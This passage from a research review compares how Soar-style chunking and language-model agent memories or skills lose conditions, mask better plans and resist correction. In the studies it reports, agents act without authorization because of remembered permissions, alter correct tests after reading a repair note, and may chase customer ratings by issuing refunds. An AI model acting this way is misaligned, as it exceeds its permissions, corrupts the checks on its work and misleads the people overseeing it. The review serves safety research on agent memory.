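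Correcting the stored item tests its effect more precisely than removing it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) uses pairs of closely matched requests, one authorized and one not. When an agent's memory of its permissions is wrong, the researchers replace it with an exact record. If the agent then stops acting without permission, the error in the memory was the cause.

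An agent that continues may be applying a correct record too broadly rather than pursuing the wrong goal. For example, it might treat "the director approved the printer's new account" as permission to pay any supplier. In Liang and colleagues' tests, even notes rated as relatively narrow led to unsafe actions 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest notes.

Tests that let an agent learn over time are harder to interpret, because its tasks change along with its memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents with and without memory the same series of emails, and those with memory committed more safety violations. But the topics of the emails also changed over time, so a rise in violations doesn't show that accumulated experience caused it. The study therefore also ran a fixed set of test requests on copies of the memory saved at different times.

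*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* isolates the effect of an agent's own past decisions by starting two runs from the same memory. After each request, one memory receives a record of the agent's decision and the other receives a notice with no content. Separating the effect of a decision from that of its reward would require two memories with the same decisions but different ratings. This comparison could show whether Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent was pursuing high ratings or only repeating its earlier refunds.

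## Which failures and fixes carry over to language-model agents

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a note on repairing tests led Claude Sonnet 5 to alter correct ones. The note acts much like an over-general chunk in Soar, since it leads the agent to do something its own reasoning would usually have avoided. But similar errors can have different causes, in which case a fix that worked in Soar may do nothing for a language-model agent.

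### Five failures compared

In this table, two failures have the same mechanism if they arise in the same way at the same stage (compiling a procedure, selecting it or carrying it out).

| Failure | Older systems | Language-model agents | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | Soar compiles a success and omits an absence it depended on | Notes on repairing tests omit that the code was correct | Same mechanism |
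| Masking | A saved route in Groundworld keeps the agent from planning a better one | Generic recipes displace better approaches on a few SkillsBench tasks | Similar symptom |
| Excess cost | Matching a rule takes longer than the reasoning it replaces | Agents read long instructions and run unnecessary checks | Similar symptom |
| Slow correction of bad rules | ACT-R's past-tense model stores its own errors and retrieves them later | AgentDriver copies errors from its memory and stores the copies | Same mechanism |
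| Outdated knowledge | A Soar chunk relies on a closing time that has since changed | Researchers warn of the risk | Nothing yet |

Language-model agents also lose conditions in a way that Soar doesn't. The compiler that kept only one of the rules "liked and downloaded" and "liked or downloaded" dropped a distinction in its source tasks. Soar keeps the superstate facts it reaches by tracing back from a result.

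The evidence on masking is weaker. In Groundworld, the learned rule settles the choice, so Soar never starts to deliberate. A language model that has read a recipe can still consider alternatives, and the SkillsBench results don't show why it sometimes fails to. Most benchmarks also record only whether the agent passed. This would hide masking, as correct answers did in the water-jar experiments. A better test would compare the quality of passing solutions with and without the skill.

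The extra computation has different sources in the two groups. An expensive chunk can set off an exponential search in a single step, but reading a skill does not. Much of the extra computation that Dong and colleagues found came from what agents did after reading, such as repeated testing. Soar's average growth effect is a closer parallel, because each installed skill adds a description that the agent has to process on every task.

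Ding and colleagues warn that an outdated summary can override fresh evidence because it matches a search more strongly. They surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to correcting or revoking it. To test the risk, a researcher could let an agent compile a skill for placing orders, then change the supplier's closing time and count the late orders the agent places before it stops using the old time.

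### Why a skill is not a production rule

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed CoALA, a framework that describes language-model agents in terms taken from the older architectures. They point out that production systems began as rules for rewriting text. The rule XYZ → XWZ, for example, replaces Y with W when Y stands between X and Z. A language model can be described in a similar way. Given a prompt X, it adds one of many possible continuations:

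X → XYᵢ, with probability P(Yᵢ | X).

In this description, a skill is part of the prompt X, so it changes the probabilities of what the model does next. The cleaning robot's chunk fires whenever its conditions match. A written skill with the same missing condition makes the robot more likely to vacuum during the exam but doesn't guarantee it, because the model may notice the sign on the door. The model may also misread a correct skill, and a different model may follow the same file differently.

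Soar also keeps a record of the facts its rules tested, which a language model's summary doesn't provide. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined how far modern agents have reproduced such mechanisms. They compared ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialized systems, using work available by July 26, 2026. They rated the kind of resemblance separately from its depth, which they scored from 0 (a shared idea) to 4 (a mechanism that changes with experience).

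In Reflexion, an agent writes comments on its failed attempts and reads them before trying again. The review gives it a 4 for depth because failures change what the agent does later. But Reflexion resembles chunking only in function, since the agent doesn't build its lessons from the facts that a solution depended on. This difference helps explain why the review uses two ratings. None of the reviewed systems combined Soar's impasses and protected substates with "condition-safe compilation", meaning that the learned rule keeps the conditions that made the solution valid. The term overstates what Soar does, because its chunks can lose such conditions too. The ratings are provisional because only one person assigned them.

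### Separate memories and shared text

Soar stores rules, facts and past events in separate memories. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes a Soar agent that must place a cue in working memory to retrieve a fact, while its if-then rules fire automatically. CoALA keeps this division in principle, but Sumers and colleagues note that language-model agents usually represent everything as text. They consider it "significantly riskier" for an agent to write new procedures than to record facts or events, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. The shopping assistant in their example can record what customers buy but can't change its own procedures.

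An agent that keeps all its memories in one text file can easily turn an event into a rule, as Liang and colleagues' agents did with a user's one-time permission. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points to a related gap in CoALA, which names separate memories for facts and events but has no separate rules for updating them. A fact should stay in memory until better evidence replaces it, whereas a record of yesterday's conversation should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit.

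However, separate memories don't keep procedures up to date, as the Soar chunk with the old closing time shows. The agent would need a link from each procedure to the facts behind it so a changed fact could trigger a review. Chalef and colleagues list a related requirement for Zep's service, that deleting a source must also remove its effect. But Zep's citations lead back to traces, so they wouldn't show that the supplier had changed its hours.

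### Dependency analysis

The closest equivalent to Soar's backward tracing is in *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026), which turns groups of similar traces into mostly fixed workflows. The system records that one tool call depends on an earlier one only if it uses a value that only the earlier call could have produced. In a trace from the payment app Venmo, for example, the request for money uses an access token that only the login call could have produced, so the workflow must log in first. If the value might have come from the user or from another call, the system marks the dependency as suspected and doesn't enforce the order.

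El Yadouni and Li scored a simplified, automatic version of this rule on 15,775 known dependencies in computer-generated travel dialogues. It found 94.3 percent of them, and 92.8 percent of the dependencies it reported were real. Assuming that each call depends on the one just before it was right only 58.4 percent of the time. However, when a value had several possible sources, the automatic version guessed the most recent one. Without guessing, it made almost no errors but found only 7.1 percent of the dependencies. Soar's filter for absent facts has a similar drawback, since switching it on can stop nearly all learning.

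The method also shares Soar's difficulty with absences, because it follows values from one call to another. In the trace of the $30 lamp refund, it would find that the refund call needs the order number from the lookup. But no call in the trace checked the approval limit, so the method would miss that the refund needed no approval because the amount was small.

Other systems look for conditions by comparing traces. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) infers which steps must come first from differences in step order across successful runs. In *SCALAR* (2026), a language model proposes the preconditions of each skill in a survival game, and the system corrects them using the first successful runs. These corrections reduced overestimates of the resources needed to mine a diamond. They also revealed survival behaviors that the game's manual doesn't mention, and success at eating a plant rose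 from 0 to 92.6 percent. Both methods need runs that differ in the relevant way. If every refund in the traces is small, comparing them won't reveal the limit.

### Refusing to compile

Like Soar's correctness filters, El Yadouni and Li's system can reject a trace instead of learning from it. It rejected three traces in which an agent updated a Spotify playlist from a to-do list. The log used the same name for adding a song, removing a song and viewing the playlist, and it didn't record which songs the agent had changed. The system couldn't determine whether to add or remove songs, so it produced no workflow. A more detailed log would probably have shown which to do, so the system should reject fewer traces from agents that keep better records.

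A workflow can also stop without acting when it meets an unfamiliar case. El Yadouni and Li compiled a workflow for the Venmo task from three traces, then tested it on each trace's task using only the methods of finding the recipient that appeared in the other two traces. The workflow passed every check on two of the tasks. On the third, the recipient was listed only in the phone's contacts, which neither of the other traces had included as a place to search, and the workflow stopped without requesting any money.

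These examples are encouraging, but they cover only two of the 56 recurring scenarios in the data, and the researchers had to translate the Venmo workflow into code by hand to run it. They didn't measure how often the system would refuse across all 56, so it's unclear how much it would fail to learn by being cautious. Chalef and colleagues' service refuses for different reasons, such as an unverified outcome or conflicting reports about whether a task succeeded. This keeps it from learning a failed procedure, but it can still learn a successful one without its limits.

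### Filters at retrieval

Retrieval-time filters have had more testing. *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates its confidence in the skills it has retrieved, based partly on how closely the task resembles past successes and how much of the goal the skills cover. If confidence is low, the agent works step by step without them. Otherwise, it arranges the skills in a graph by what each requires and produces, then checks each skill's preconditions before running it and its result afterward. When a check fails, the agent tries a local repair, such as inserting a missing step or substituting another skill.

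Across eight models and four benchmarks, GraSP always scored higher than an agent given the same skills as a simple list. With DeepSeek V3.2, it gained 5.7 points on one set of ALFWorld tasks and 5.3 points on one set of tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. The option to work without skills accounted for only 0.9 and 0.8 points of these gains, and most of the rest came from the graph and the repairs. Fan and Lan had listed this combination of selection, checking, repair and fallback as missing from modern agents, but removed it from their list when they found GraSP.

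The precondition check covers only the conditions the agent knows about. If the cancellation skill for unshipped orders requires an order number but not that the order is unshipped, an order already on a truck passes the check. The check also shows only that a skill can run, so it can't detect masking. In Groundworld, the second check simulated the saved plan to see whether it was still good. A language-model agent would need a simulator, or a way to estimate how well it would do without the skill. SkillApt makes such an estimate from pairs of past runs, but it seems to have learned little about when each skill applies.

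### Deletion and gradual adoption

To delete procedures by utility, as PRODIGY did, a designer must estimate how much each one saves compared with having no procedure. Fan and Lan describe a memory system called CURATOR that estimates how much each record helps, subtracts the harm the record does, and divides the result by the record's size in bytes. The agent uses this score to decide which records to keep, share and trust. Xiong and colleagues' tests of deletion show that such estimates need a reliable grader.

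Deleting a skill is fairly safe if the model can do the task without it, as PRODIGY could without a control rule. But agents rarely passed the SkillsBench flood-risk task without its skill, so an agent that deleted the skill would lose nearly all its ability to do that task. Such a skill resembles a pivotal case in case-based reasoning, and the agent should keep it even if it is rarely needed.

Under gradual adoption, an agent would have to see a procedure succeed several times before relying on it. Zep's service doesn't require this by default. SkVM, another system in Fan and Lan's review, waits until a pattern has proved stable before replacing model calls with compiled code, and restores an earlier version if results get worse. A proper test would give two agents the same skills and let only one use them immediately, but Fan and Lan don't report such a comparison.

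Waiting for more successes would not have stopped Liang and colleagues' agents from adopting the harmful test-repair procedure, because changing the test was right in all ten practice sessions. Waiting helps only if the successes come from different situations. For instance, a designer could require a refund skill to succeed on both cheap and expensive items before the agent uses it unsupervised.

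### Correcting decisions

Robo-Soar couldn't edit its faulty chunk, so it learned a second chunk that overrode the first. A language-model agent can rewrite a faulty skill directly, which is simpler but can introduce new mistakes. *SkillSentry* (2026) uses a language model to compare successful and failed runs and revise the suggestions and warnings attached to each step. If a warning doesn't cover a risky action seen in the failed runs, the model changes the warning.

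GraSP's repairs are more like Robo-Soar's method, because they change the current plan, not the stored skill. When a precondition failed, the agent recovered 84.2 percent of the time with local repairs, compared with 61.8 percent when it made a whole new plan. In both systems, correction starts with a visible failure, so an unnecessary refund that pleases the customer would not trigger it.

An agent that adds a correction without removing the old instruction may also follow the wrong one. Soar's fixed order for comparing preferences prevented this in Robo-Soar. A language model with both "refund at once" and "wait for the parcel" in its context has to infer which takes priority. A designer can avoid this conflict by replacing the old text, and can keep earlier versions in case the change makes things worse, as Zep's service does.

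### The case for applying the old lessons

A successful run doesn't show which of its circumstances mattered. This is the main lesson of the older work, and it doesn't depend on production rules. El Yadouni and Li at first assumed in their own analysis that an agent needed the methods it had used. In one of their Venmo traces, the agent found the recipient through the phone's contacts, and they concluded that the workflow needed both that method and the search of Venmo friends. They withdrew the claim when further runs showed that the phone's contacts would have worked in all three tasks.

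Language models also seem to benefit from explicit conditions like those older planners used. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) argue in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* for storing tasks as graphs of goals and their prerequisites. In the Minecraft experiment they cite, a language model built such a graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. The graph records, for example, that a diamond axe requires diamonds, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and the pickaxe requires iron ingots. On tasks that involved crafting diamond items, Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded 66.1 percent of the time with the graph and never with the other methods tested.

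This is good evidence for stating prerequisites explicitly, but weaker evidence for the old learning methods. The graph came from documentation, not from the agent's experience, and it doesn't change as the agent plays. Minecraft's recipes are also fixed and well documented, unlike most office work. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of collecting and maintaining this kind of knowledge helped end the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Sumers and colleagues attribute the decline of cognitive architectures partly to the number of rules people had to write.

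A language model could write many of those rules. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a model translates plain-language descriptions into Soar rules, and Soar runs them immediately to provide feedback. This restores exact matching, but if a description leaves out a condition, the rule may too.

### The case for relying on the model's judgment

A production rule is limited to its conditions, while a language model applies general knowledge to every skill it reads. That knowledge may include the fact that people don't vacuum during exams, even if the skill doesn't mention exams. One could therefore argue that missing conditions matter less as models improve, and that filters and formal preconditions address a problem that will largely disappear. Some results support this argument. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on permissions, Claude Fable 5 acted without asking far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6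 when each had its own note. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, a model that decided on its own whether to load a skill solved as many tasks as SkillApt did with its record of past runs.

The model loaded a skill almost every time, so that last result doesn't show that it can judge when to use one. It did well mainly because the skills rarely did harm on that set. On the medical tasks in the second test, always loading the skill lowered the number solved.

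Designers also cannot assume that a model's judgment stays the same after it reads a skill. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely altered a correct test without memory, but usually did so with its note. Claude Fable 5's results suggest that newer models may be less affected, but they come from a different experiment, and even there the model was somewhat more likely to act without asking when it had its note.

Explicit conditions don't remove the need for judgment, since the model often has to decide whether a condition holds. Leung and colleagues consider a silent mistake in that decision the most dangerous failure of their approach. If a model wrongly decides that "the environment is safe", the record of its work will show every prerequisite satisfied in the right order. They recommend requiring evidence from the environment for high-stakes conditions and referring uncertain cases to a person.

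A model's judgment is most likely to make up for a missing condition when the model can see that something is wrong, as with the sign on the exam room door. It helps less when the condition depends on information the model doesn't have. A support agent might suspect that expensive refunds need approval, but it can't work out from an order that this shop's limit is $200. It would have to look up the policy or ask someone, and a skill compiled from the $30 lamp refund contains neither step.
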